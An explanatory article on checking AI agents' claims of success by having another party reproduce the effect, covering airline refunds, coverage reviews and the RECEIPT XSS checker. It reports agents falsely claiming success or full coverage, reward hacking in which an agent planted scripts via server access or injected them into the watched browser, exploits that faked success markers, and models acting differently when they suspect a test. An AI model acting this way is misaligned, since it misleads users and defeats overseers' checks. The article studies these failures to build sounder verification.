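# Checking an AI agent's claims by having another party reproduce the effect

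## What it means to check a claim from another party's position

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and operate other companies' systems. When it stops, it usually writes a short message about what it achieved, and any supporting evidence usually comes from the agent too. Checking by reproduction means accepting such a message only after somebody else has made the effect happen again, or has seen it from a place the agent does not control. Similarly, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside a company as more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside it.

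*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that announces a "refund of $686 processed to your card" while the airline's database has no record of one. The *claimed effect* is the change or event in the world that the agent says it produced or found, in this case $686 returned to the passenger's card. The message is a *self-report*, which is the agent's own statement that the effect occurred, including any evidence the agent gathered itself.

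### Four ways to check a refund

The airline can establish little from reading the message except that the agent wrote it. In Advani's airline tasks, agents falsely announced success in 45% of their failures.

It could read the log of the agent's tool calls instead. If the log contains no call to the refund system, the claim is almost certainly false, so this check can catch the $686 case. A log that does contain the call is harder to interpret. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates action claims ("I submitted the refund") from outcome claims ("the money is on your card"). A reader can match an action claim to the tool call that performed the action. Checking an outcome claim requires another call that verified the outcome, and often there isn't one. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent ran a code-checking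 tool over 236 files and kept only one line of the output, which gave the file count and running time and showed that the tool had made no fixes. The agent then told its user that everything was clean, although the line showed only that the tool had finished running.

An accurate log can show a refund as "succeeded" when the customer has not received the money. According to *Understanding refund statuses*, from the payment company Stripe, the label "Refunded" means that Stripe has initiated the refund, with no guarantee that the money has reached the customer. For refunds by bank transfer, Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments* defines "succeeded" as a refund that Stripe expects to arrive, though the customer's bank can still send the money back. If the agent keeps its own log, the log is also still a self-report. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an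 audit built on such logs "a narrative, not evidence."

A third option is to rerun the agent's steps where the agent ran them. *Replay* means running what the agent submitted again, from a known starting state, to see whether the effect recurs; a rerun in the agent's own workspace is a weak form of it, because nobody outside has fixed that state. It still catches a good many honest mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, gave a second model, with no memory of the first one's work, access to the first one's live workspace so that it could run its own checks and send back what it found. The share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, rose by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on the design. Now suppose that the airline's agent has spent the whole session connected to a test copy of the payment system. The second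 run goes to the same test copy and succeeds just as the first did. (A refund is an awkward thing to rerun anyway, since a real one would pay the passenger twice.)

The last option is to look at the passenger's account, which doesn't require repeating the refund. This changes the *vantage point*, meaning the account, machine, permissions and instruments used to observe the effect. Looking up the resulting state through another party's access is called a *read-back*, and the banking system already supports one for refunds. Stripe's *How to trace a refund using reference numbers* describes a number that customers can take to their own bank to trace a particular refund.

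Without a reference number or some similar link, the passenger's card account is the best evidence that a refund arrived but rather poor evidence of who sent it, since a human clerk could have issued it after the passenger complained. The reference number identifies the specific refund, which the airline can then match to the agent's call.

### The general form of the check

The same check works for claims that don't involve money. In its general form, the submitted artifact must produce a named effect, recorded by a named observer, when it is run from a known state under named roles. The artifact may be a patch, a formal proof or, in security work, a *proof of concept* (PoC), which is a script or input that should trigger a reported bug or vulnerability. *RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) applies this form to attacks on websites. It replays the agent's script with only an attacker's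 login and accepts it only if code then runs in a victim's browser. The refund claim has no artifact to run, so the check needs only a named effect ($686, under this reference number) and a named observer (the passenger's bank).

The *checker* is the program, person or other agent that decides whether to accept the claim. The *success signal* is the observable event that the checker takes to mean the effect occurred. A checker that uses Stripe's "succeeded" as its signal will sometimes accept a false claim, which is a *false acceptance*. One that looks at the passenger's card on the second day will reject some true claims, because refunds take five to ten business days. Each of these is a *false rejection*. *Precision* is the share of accepted claims that are true. It ignores false rejections, so a checker can achieve high precision by rejecting nearly everything.

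Some false acceptances come from bad luck or weak testing. Others come from *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the checker without achieving what it was meant to measure. The name comes from training, where passing a check earns the model a reward, but the problem is the same when passing only gets a report accepted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes this distinction for coding agents, and its definition of hacking includes even passing the tests by looking up the project's original fix. Whether that should count depends on what the check is for. Looking up the fix invalidates a measurement of the agent's skill, but it may not matter to an owner who only wants the bug fixed.

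To prevent reward hacking, the checker has to keep the claimant from controlling four things. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long programming tasks whose graders must run code the agent wrote, has a defence for each.

1. **The starting state.** The grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source files and ignores any finished binary left in the workspace. A fresh copy of the system that holds nothing the agent left behind is a *clean environment*. For the refund, this means the live payment system and not the test copy.
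2. **The permissions used.** The agent's code runs as an ordinary user without special rights. An airline agent with write access to the refund database could insert the very record that a careless checker looks up.
3. **The instrument that records the effect.** The agent's code can neither write to the file that holds the score nor read the expected outputs, and the grader kills the agent's processes before it computes the score. The passenger's bank statement meets this condition; a confirmation email that the agent sends does not.
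4. **The statement of what counts as success.** One task asks for an interpreter for the programming language Lua, in which the command "assert" should halt a program when a condition is false. If success meant only that every test program runs to the end, an interpreter whose assert never fails would pass. The grader therefore includes programs that must stop with an error.

The fourth item is the easiest to leave to the claimant without noticing. *AnyPoC* (2026), a system for confirming bug reports, has a separate agent write down which signal would prove the bug before rerunning the PoC in a fresh workspace. But that agent chooses the signal after reading the claimant's report and logs, so the claimant still has some influence over what counts as proof. *Mjolnir* (2026), which looks for flaws in security chips and their firmware, uses a gate that compares the agent's claim with the changes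 the agent made to the code. The gate can only downgrade a claim, which stops an agent from "proving" a flaw by deleting the safeguard that would have prevented it. The gate ignores whether the agent's test passed, because a test can pass either by triggering the bug or by confirming that everything is fine. A final reviewer has to decide which of these happened.

### Claims about one case and claims about every case

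"The agent handles refunds correctly" needs much more evidence than "this refund reached this passenger." The latter is an *existence claim*, meaning that at least one such case exists, and one good replay can establish it. The former is a *general claim* about all cases, so replaying some of them can refute it but cannot establish it.

A recent example from mathematics shows how little work the first kind can take. The Jacobian conjecture held that a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable helped find a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao writes the map out in three lines in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which can be confirmed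 for all points at once by expanding a polynomial expression. The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it, since that would mean sending one point back to three places. Anyone can check this by substituting the numbers, regardless of how the model found them or what it wrote about them. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the whole argument in the proof-checking program Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

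The Pólya conjecture is a general claim with no such shortcut. It held that, up to any given number, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd count of prime factors. It is false, but the smallest number at which it fails is 906,150,257, so somebody testing it case by case would have seen more than 900 million passes in a row.

Most claims about repaired software are of this second kind. "The program no longer crashes" is a general claim, unlike the existence claim "this input crashes the program", and rerunning the old input tests only one case of it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that tests can reveal bugs but can never prove there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds an exception, which Dijkstra also allowed, for programs with a finite number of possible inputs, since one can try them all.

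A failed replay does not disprove a claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Similarly, a proof of concept (PoC) that doesn't work may only be a bad PoC for a real bug. *Mjolnir* handles this well by having its reviewer close a finding after a failed PoC only if the attempt uncovered a guard that prevents the attack, which is positive evidence that the flaw cannot be exploited.

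### Reading a perfect record

"This checker never accepts a false claim" is a general claim too, and usually the evidence for it is a run of cases without an error. Statistics puts a limit on what such a run supports. Suppose that a fraction p of the claims a checker accepts are false, and that the cases are independent. The chance that n accepted claims all turn out true is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run that long would happen only one time in twenty:

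(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this bound for small drug trials in which no patient suffers harm. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for larger n the bound is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this simpler version to surgeons.

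| Cases without an error | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

All 30 accepted findings in Lyu and colleagues' main test were true, a measured precision of 100%. But even if 9.5% of accepted findings were false in the long run, 30 true findings in a row would still occur about 5% of the time, since 0.05^(1/30) is about 0.905. The data therefore support a precision of probably at least 90.5%, which is a strong result but doesn't show that false findings are never accepted.

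Even the 9.5% bound assumes that the 30 cases are independent, and at least two of the applications in that test supplied two findings each. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction for related cases, which divides the number of cases by 1.9 when they come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Thirty cases would then count as about 16, and the bound would rise to roughly 17%. Kaur treats this only as a rough guide.

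Thirty accepted findings limit the share of *accepted* claims that are false, but they do not directly measure how often the checker passes an *untrue* claim. Measuring that requires counting the untrue claims submitted to it. The two rates can be far apart when true claims are rare. *The First Positive* works through a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. The test's calculated precision is 100% if there are no false positives in 13,000 healthy people, but 4.9% if there is one. By the same arithmetic, a checker's precision will fall if an agent starts submitting mostly untrue claims, even though the checker has not changed.

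The bound fails altogether when an adversary picks the cases, because the formula assumes that future claims resemble past ones. Suppose a checker has a flaw that ordinary claims almost never trigger. Thirty ordinary cases will very likely miss it, but an agent that has found the flaw can exploit it in every later claim, raising the error rate from near zero to near 100%. Kaur states the general result that a checker's error-free record on test cases puts no upper bound on its error rate on real ones unless an assumption links the two. Lyu and colleagues saw this happen in practice when they ran their agent against a looser checker, which tested only whether code had run in a browser. The checker accepted 111 findings, of which 10 were real.

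Attacking the checker on purpose is the obvious remedy, but those attempts must also be counted carefully. If an expert tries a hundred attacks, each shaped by the result of the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. With one trial (n = 1), the formula gives an upper bound of 95%.

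## How often agents' own reports of success are wrong

The simplest checker accepts whatever the agent reports. Measuring how often those reports are wrong requires a record of the outcome that the agent didn't write. Benchmarks are a convenient source of such records because a program grades each run by examining the system afterwards.

Advani compared agents' claims with such grades on two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, a language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company, and the agent being tested plays the customer service representative. When the conversation ends, a program compares the state of the system with the state the task required. Advani took 9,876 graded runs from the public leaderboard, covering eight models: GPT-5.2, GLM-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

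The grade shows whether the task failed, but not what the agent told the customer. So Advani searched the closing message of every failed run for two lists of phrases, one that counted as claims of success (such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set") and one that counted as admissions of failure (such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human"). A failed run is a *false success* if its closing message contains a claim and no admission, an honest failure if it contains an admission and no claim, and ambiguous otherwise. A human reader checked 200 of these labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

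This measure is slightly imprecise. If a customer asks for two changes and the agent makes one, confirms it, and botches the other, the run fails. The confirmation can then count as a false success even though it is true.

In the other benchmark, AppWorld, agents carry out chores in simulated shopping, music, email and payment apps. They finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so their claims can be read without matching phrases. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome, so Advani set them aside. The other two produced 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, and the agents had marked 75.8% of those "success". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2024 or earlier, so this figure is weak evidence about current agents.

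| Setting | Failed runs | Failures reported as successes | Success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | at least 11% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | at least 12% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | at least 0.4% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the counts in Advani's paper, which doesn't include it. It is the column that matters to somebody reading a success message, because that person knows what the agent claimed but not whether the task failed. The airline tasks had about 177 false successes and 1,404 real ones, so even if every real success ended with a clear claim, about 11% of the claims were false (177 of 1,581). On AppWorld, agents with the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims (71%) were false.

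Most of the gap between 11% and 71% comes from differences in how often the agents succeeded. The airline agents completed 78% of their tasks, so even if they had reported failures as successes at AppWorld's rate of 75.8%, only about 18% of their success claims would have been false. An agent can therefore report most of its failures as successes and still make mostly true success claims, as long as its tasks are easy enough that it rarely fails.

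Models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 reported 13% of its tau2-bench failures as successes, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking reported 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in its false successes it tended to reason that the action should have worked rather than look up whether it had.

### Spotting false claims from the transcript

A natural remedy is to have a second language model read the transcript and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with several prompts. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level, which Advani turned into a suspicion score.

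The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a judge's performance. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing yields 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. A judge that scores below 0.5 tends to give real successes the higher suspicion scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.640, and several combinations of judge and prompt did slightly worse than guessing.

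The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with confident closing phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points more "completed" than runs with admissions of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Tone helps pick out agents that admit failure, but it is nearly useless for separating false successes from real ones, because both usually end confidently. Sonnet scored 0.576 with the closing message left in and did best when Advani deleted it.

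Giving the judges more information didn't help much. Advani gave three of them the full task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken, and Sonnet scored 0.632. A careful reader could have compared that list with the tool calls in the transcript. Stronger models may do this better, since even the best judge here dates from 2025.

Simple text classifiers did better. They used TF-IDF, which describes a text by its words and word pairs and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. A standard statistical model then learned from labelled runs which words and pairs tend to accompany a false success. On tasks absent from its training data, the classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.83. The labels came from phrases in the closing message, which a classifier could simply relearn, but a version trained on everything except that message still scored 0.924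 on a random split of the runs, against 0.934 for one trained on that message alone.

Advani reports an even wider gap on AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.95, but both scores are much less informative than they appear because the test included no real successes. The judges saw 100 false successes and 100 honest failures and had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so the right answer was always "no". A judge that answered "no" every time with equal confidence would score exactly 0.5, so 0.54 is not evidence of bad judging. (Sonnet's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 do suggest that it was more likely to accept the false successes than the honest failures.) The classifier only had to separate failures that the agent reported as successes from failures that the agent admitted, which an operator can already do by reading the status field.

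The paper's estimate of how much work the classifier would save has a similar problem. Advani calculates that if staff reviewed the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench runs, they would find 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the paper's precision and recall figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. The AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, and it still favours the classifier, though by less than the gap between 72% and 13% suggests.

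The classifier's main weakness is that it performs poorly on new kinds of task. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, hardly better than the best judge. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest version's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83. Someone has to find out what really happened to produce those labels, so the classifier can extend an independent check to more cases but can't replace it. Even on familiar tasks, half of the runs it flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms. It doesn't check the database, and only estimates how much a run resembles earlier runs that went wrong.

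### Does a second observer make agents more honest?

The 3% in telecom stands out in Advani's table. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the system. In telecom, the simulated customer has a phone, can change its settings and can see whether it works. Agents may be less likely to make false claims when somebody else could notice, though the 3% alone doesn't establish this.

The labelling probably can't account for telecom's lower rate of false successes. The phrase lists may suit refunds, bookings and orders better than phone repairs, and they would miss a message like "your data is working again". But a message that matches neither list counts as ambiguous, and only 18% of telecom failures were ambiguous. Even if all of those were false successes, the total would be 21%, less than half the airline figure.

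The kind of task might explain the difference between the domains. A phone that still has no signal is an obvious failure, whereas a refund that never reached the database leaves no trace in the conversation. Advani has only one domain with a second observer and only 15 false successes in it, and says this isn't enough to separate the observer's effect from other differences between the domains. A fair test would run the same airline tasks twice and let the customer look up the booking in only one version.

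A small experiment by an independent developer suggests that obvious failures can make an agent more honest, even without a second observer. The developer gave two fairly small models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, four tasks in a web browser and ran each model on each task 20 times. A program compared the final page with a success condition that the developer had fixed in advance and hidden from the agent. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent failed but reported success, and it did not report failure in any run. Failure rates varied widely by task. Both models passed the login task every time, but together they failed 38 of 40 attempts at a counting task.

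The developer then deliberately broke the login task by clearing the browser's cookies halfway through, which brought back the login page. Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. This is weak evidence because it covers one model on one task, in a test harness that the developer wrote and ran alone. Still, it fits the second explanation of the telecom result at least as well as the first, because the failure was hard to miss and the agent had no audience.

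### Newer models and unfinished work

Current models still misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Each task was possible but tedious. The agent had to review a collection of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and say how it had scoped its review. Every collection fit in the model's context window, so no agent had to skip a file for lack of room.

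A program checked the recorded tool calls and counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to that file had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. When reporting on these incomplete reviews, agents explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of cases, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews.

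At least 53% of the explicit claims of full coverage were false. There were 409 false claims, and at most 366 claims could have been true because only 366 reviews were complete.

Smyth and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to classify the reports. They gave it a list of the files that the agent had and hadn't opened, so it only had to compare the report with that list. This is much easier than working out what had happened, as Advani's judges had to do. The list was available because the tool log records file reads, but the log doesn't show whether the review's conclusions were correct.

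The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in coverage missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete.

The share of incomplete reviews that were reported misleadingly ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and was about 75% for Claude Fable 5. The type of misreporting also varied. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, but in 66% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete, so a checker that looks only for false statements would miss most of its misleading reports.

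In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to hand parts of the review to subagents, which are copies of a model that report back to it. More runs covered every file, but when a run missed something, the final report didn't mention the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

These rates shouldn't be applied to agent work in general. The study used only five scenarios, and the researchers made them large and complicated partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

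It is less clear why agents do this. Training may reward reports that look complete because the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing summary. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this, but they point out that OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

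OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, both new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test for this problem called "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as their predecessor, according to the summary of the card reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

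According to the same summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If models report more carefully when they suspect a test, figures like these understate how often their reports are wrong in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own results, although they wrote their prompts to look like ordinary work.

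## Confirming an exploit in the victim's browser

An agent that reports a security flaw claims that an attacker could use it to do something, and a checker can test this claim by trying to do the same thing. *Cross-site scripting* (XSS) is a demanding test of this approach because the effect takes place on the victim's computer, and an agent can fake it in several ways.

Many websites show visitors text that other people wrote, such as comments, profile names and page titles. Web pages also contain JavaScript programs, which browsers run automatically. A site must therefore display any JavaScript in a comment as text. If it doesn't, an attacker can post a program as a comment, and it will run in the browser of everyone who opens the page. The browser treats the program as part of the site, so the program can generally do whatever the visitor could do there, such as read private messages or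 change account settings.

In a cross-site scripting (XSS) attack, the server passes the attacker's code to a victim, whose browser runs it, without the attacker breaking into the server. Proving the flaw requires showing that someone with only an attacker's access can run code of their choosing in another person's browser. Running it in one's own browser proves nothing, because anyone can do that on any site. A script that an administrator adds through a feature meant for that purpose doesn't count either, because the site's owners already trust administrators to add scripts.

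Agents often report an exploit without confirming that it runs in a browser. Lyu and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find XSS flaws in the latest versions of 50 open-source web applications and to test each one before reporting it. The agent reported 27 flaws, of which 10 were real. In most of the false reports, it had sent a test script to the site, downloaded the resulting page with a command-line tool and found the script in the page's source. This shows that the server sent the script back, but not that a browser would run it. For instance, a script inside a text box is in the page's source but is treated as text. Only four of the agent's exploits for the 10 real flaws worked as written, and the researchers had to repair the other six.

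Some research systems accept similar evidence. *CrossPloit* (2026), a benchmark for adapting known exploits to other versions of a program, includes an example XSS check that passes if the server returns an HTML page containing the injected script unchanged. This is stricter than looking for the text anywhere, because many sites neutralise scripts by altering their punctuation. However, no browser runs the page. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system that rebuilds and exploits flaws from the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The paper counts 65 of 142 XSS flaws as reproduced, although CVE-GENIE works only from the command line and browser support is left to future work. Presumably many of those 65 rest on what the server sent back.

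### What RECEIPT lets the agent control

RECEIPT, the checker that Lyu and colleagues built, separates searching for a flaw from testing it. During the search, the agent has the application's source code, a command line on the server, a browser, and the passwords of all the test accounts. This access makes it much better at finding flaws. Three automated scanners that worked only from the outside failed to get past the start, login or status pages on 19 to 28 of the 50 applications, and none of them found a real flaw.

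The same access would let the agent fake a result, so RECEIPT accepts nothing from the search as evidence. The agent can only submit a proof of concept, which consists of a script for the attacker, an address for the victim to visit, and a list of actions for the victim to take. RECEIPT replays these in a second copy of the application, where the agent does not control the four things that a claimant must not control: the starting state, the permissions, the instrument and the definition of success.

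Before every submission, RECEIPT restores the website to its starting state, a fresh copy that the agent has never touched. If an exploit depends on a page or uploaded file, the attacker's script has to recreate that page or file through the website.

The limits on permissions are harder to set, because real attacks often take several steps and depend on what the site sends back. RECEIPT therefore lets the attacker's script contain any code, but runs it in a sandbox where it can only send web requests to the application. The script has no command line and no direct access to the application's files or database. It starts with only the attacker's account. Because the agent may have seen an administrator's password during the search, RECEIPT changes the passwords of all accounts with more rights than the attacker's. An exploit that gains administrator rights through a genuine flaw still works,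 because the limit on account access applies only at the start.

RECEIPT checks the exploit in a real browser logged in as the victim, and the agent may not supply any code for this step. If it could, it could run a script in the browser directly, without involving the website. Instead, RECEIPT performs the victim's actions from a fixed list of ordinary ones, such as clicking, filling in a field and scrolling. It also strips login details out of the address the victim visits, so that the agent can't swap in a different user.

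Before the page loads, RECEIPT adds a function to the victim's browser and generates a random token that is valid for one attempt. It gives the token to the attacker's script, which has to include it in the attack. RECEIPT accepts the finding only if code in the victim's page calls the function with that token. Text that is only displayed on the page can't call a function, and a script left over from an earlier attempt wouldn't have the current token. A call with the right token also shows that the attacker had considerable control over what ran, and didn't just trigger a script already on the site.

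The definition of success is the same for every submission. Before each run, the researchers write down who the attacker and the victim are, using the application's security documentation where it exists. An anonymous visitor might attack a logged-in user in one application, while an ordinary user might attack an administrator in another. The agent can't change these roles after finding an exploit that works only with different ones.

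One flaw that RECEIPT confirmed was in Docmost, an open-source wiki whose developers have since fixed it. Docmost users can attach SVG images to their pages. These files can contain scripts, so it is risky to let a browser open other people's SVG files directly. Docmost also has a public address for profile pictures and logos, which its developers meant to serve only safe formats such as JPG and PNG. But Docmost checked only part of the requested file's location, so a carefully written link could make that address serve an attachment. The agent found the flaw by reading the code and noticing how the two features could combine.

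In the replay, the attacker's script logged in as an ordinary user, created content, and uploaded a harmless file to learn where Docmost stored attachments. It then uploaded an SVG file containing a second script and built the link. The victim was a guest with a separate browser and no account. The list of victim actions was empty because the SVG's script ran as soon as the browser opened the link.

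An agent with a command line on the server could have caused the same event far more easily by writing a file straight into the application's storage. A checker that watched only the browser could not have distinguished this from an attack through the website. RECEIPT can make this distinction because everything the attacker did in its replay went through the website.

### Why a real browser first made precision worse

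Lyu and colleagues tested what each mechanism contributes by running the same agent on 27 of the 50 applications with five versions of the checker, each adding one mechanism to the previous version.

| Checker | Reports | True | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| + a script must run in a real browser | 111 | 10 | 101 | 9% |
| + each replay starts from a fresh copy | 67 | 13 | 54 | 19% |
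| + limits on the attacker's script and the victim's actions | 32 | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| + fixed roles for attacker and victim (full RECEIPT) | 14 | 14 | 0 | 100% |

The browser check works as intended in that text on a page no longer counts as a running script. Precision still fell because the agent's behavior changed. When it judged its own work, it often decided early that it had succeeded, and stopped. With the browser check, it could see when an attempt had failed, so it kept trying, and using its access to the server was an easier way to pass than finding a flaw. Lyu and colleagues saw it frequently run commands on the server to change the database or files, which made the browser run a script without any XSS flaw.

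They sort these shortcuts into three kinds of reward hacking. In *contamination*, the agent uses access that no real attacker would have to plant the script, or even the flaw that it later claims to find. In *self-injection*, it puts the script directly into the browser that the checker is watching. In a *threat-model mismatch*, the script runs, but the attacker has rights that a real attacker would lack, or is the only person harmed.

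The measures in the later rows of the table prevent these. A fresh copy removes whatever the agent planted during the search, and the limits on both halves of the submission stop the agent from injecting scripts into the browser. The 18 false reports remaining in the fourth row depended on the agent acting as a trusted or more privileged user. Some of these may be honest misunderstandings of what counts as an attack, but fixed roles exclude them all.

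The strictest checker also ended up with the most true findings, 14 against 5 for self-judgment, probably because the agent received feedback after each rejection and could keep searching until it had spent its budget of $20 per application. With a fixed set of claims, a stricter checker would normally accept fewer true ones. Lyu and colleagues attribute the low count under self-judgment to the agent stopping once it wrongly believes it has succeeded. This probably applies to the later rows too, because an agent that can no longer pass with a shortcut has more reason to look for a real flaw. The evidence for those rows is thin, though, as true findings rose only from 10 to 14 over three steps, and some of that could be chance.

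The table also doesn't show which mechanisms matter most. Fixed roles raise precision from 44% to 100%, but only because the other defences were already in place. If the researchers had added roles straight after the browser check, the agent could still have planted scripts in the database.

### How much the perfect record supports

RECEIPT accepted 30 findings on the 50 applications, and all of them were true. When the agent judged its own findings, 10 of the 27 it accepted were true. RECEIPT's 30 findings included 24 previously unknown flaws. By the time of the paper, maintainers had acknowledged 12 of these flaws and had either fixed them or scheduled a fix.

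Lyu and colleagues counted a finding as true if the attacker's script ran in the victim's browser under the intended roles, which is almost exactly what RECEIPT tests. The 100% figure therefore shows mainly that RECEIPT applies its own definition correctly. The maintainers' responses are more independent evidence that the definition is good, but they cover only half of the new flaws and give little indication of how much each flaw matters.

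A second test used 45 older versions of applications, each with a disclosed XSS flaw that the developers had since fixed. All the disclosures came after the model's training cutoff, and the researchers removed later code history and any mention of the flaw. RECEIPT confirmed a real exploit in 22 of the 45 (49%), which the paper calls detection. In 16 (36%), the confirmed exploits included one for the known flaw; the paper calls this recovery. In the other six, the agent found a different real flaw. RECEIPT accepted no false findings in this test either.

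The zero-failures bound was 9.5% for the 30 findings from the main test. For the 14 in the last row of the table, it is 19.3%. If each of the 22 applications in the second test adds one clean finding to the 30, the total is 52, and the bound falls to

1 − 0.05^(1/52) ≈ 5.6%

The real bound is somewhat higher, because the 45 targets came from only 34 applications and their results are not fully independent.

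These cases are better evidence than 52 routine ones would be, since they came from an agent that had exploited weaker versions of the checker. But they all came from one agent running one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. A stronger model might find a way around RECEIPT that this one missed, and the bound doesn't cover that.

The roles are another weak point because people assign them by hand. If someone labels a user as an "attacker" when the application deliberately lets that user write HTML, RECEIPT will confirm a normal feature as a flaw. Lyu and colleagues consider this the most serious kind of role mistake. They fixed the roles before each run so that nobody could adjust them to suit a finding, but the roles could still be wrong. The replay also leaves out external defences, such as a web application firewall, that might block the attack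 on a live site.

RECEIPT's rate of false rejections is unknown. It confirmed nothing in 23 of the 45 known cases, and Lyu and colleagues attribute all 23 to the search. Either the agent didn't find the flawed code, or it suspected a flaw but couldn't build a proof of concept that RECEIPT accepted. The second group could include working exploits that RECEIPT wrongly rejected.

That could plausibly happen. A site may limit the attacker's text to a few characters, which leaves room for a short script but not for one that calls the function with the token. Some flaws may be exploitable only in browsers other than Chromium, the one RECEIPT uses. A fairly simple way to measure this directly would be to write a working exploit by hand for each of the 45 known flaws, submit them all, and count the refusals.

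### Other signals and who produces them

Other kinds of flaw need other success signals. How far a checker can trust a signal depends largely on who or what produces it.

A message printed by the proof of concept is the weakest evidence, because the claimant writes the program that prints it. In *POC-GYM* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote exploits for 20 known flaws in Java software. Each exploit had to check that its attack had worked and then print a marker. In 116 of 338 runs, the exploit passed the system's checks. The researchers then traced which parts of the software each passing exploit had executed and found that only 65 had reached the code containing the flaw. The other 51, or 44% of those that passed, were false acceptances.

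Some of these exploits contained their own copy of the vulnerable code and attacked that. Others had the expected result written into them. One printed a success message even when its test had failed.

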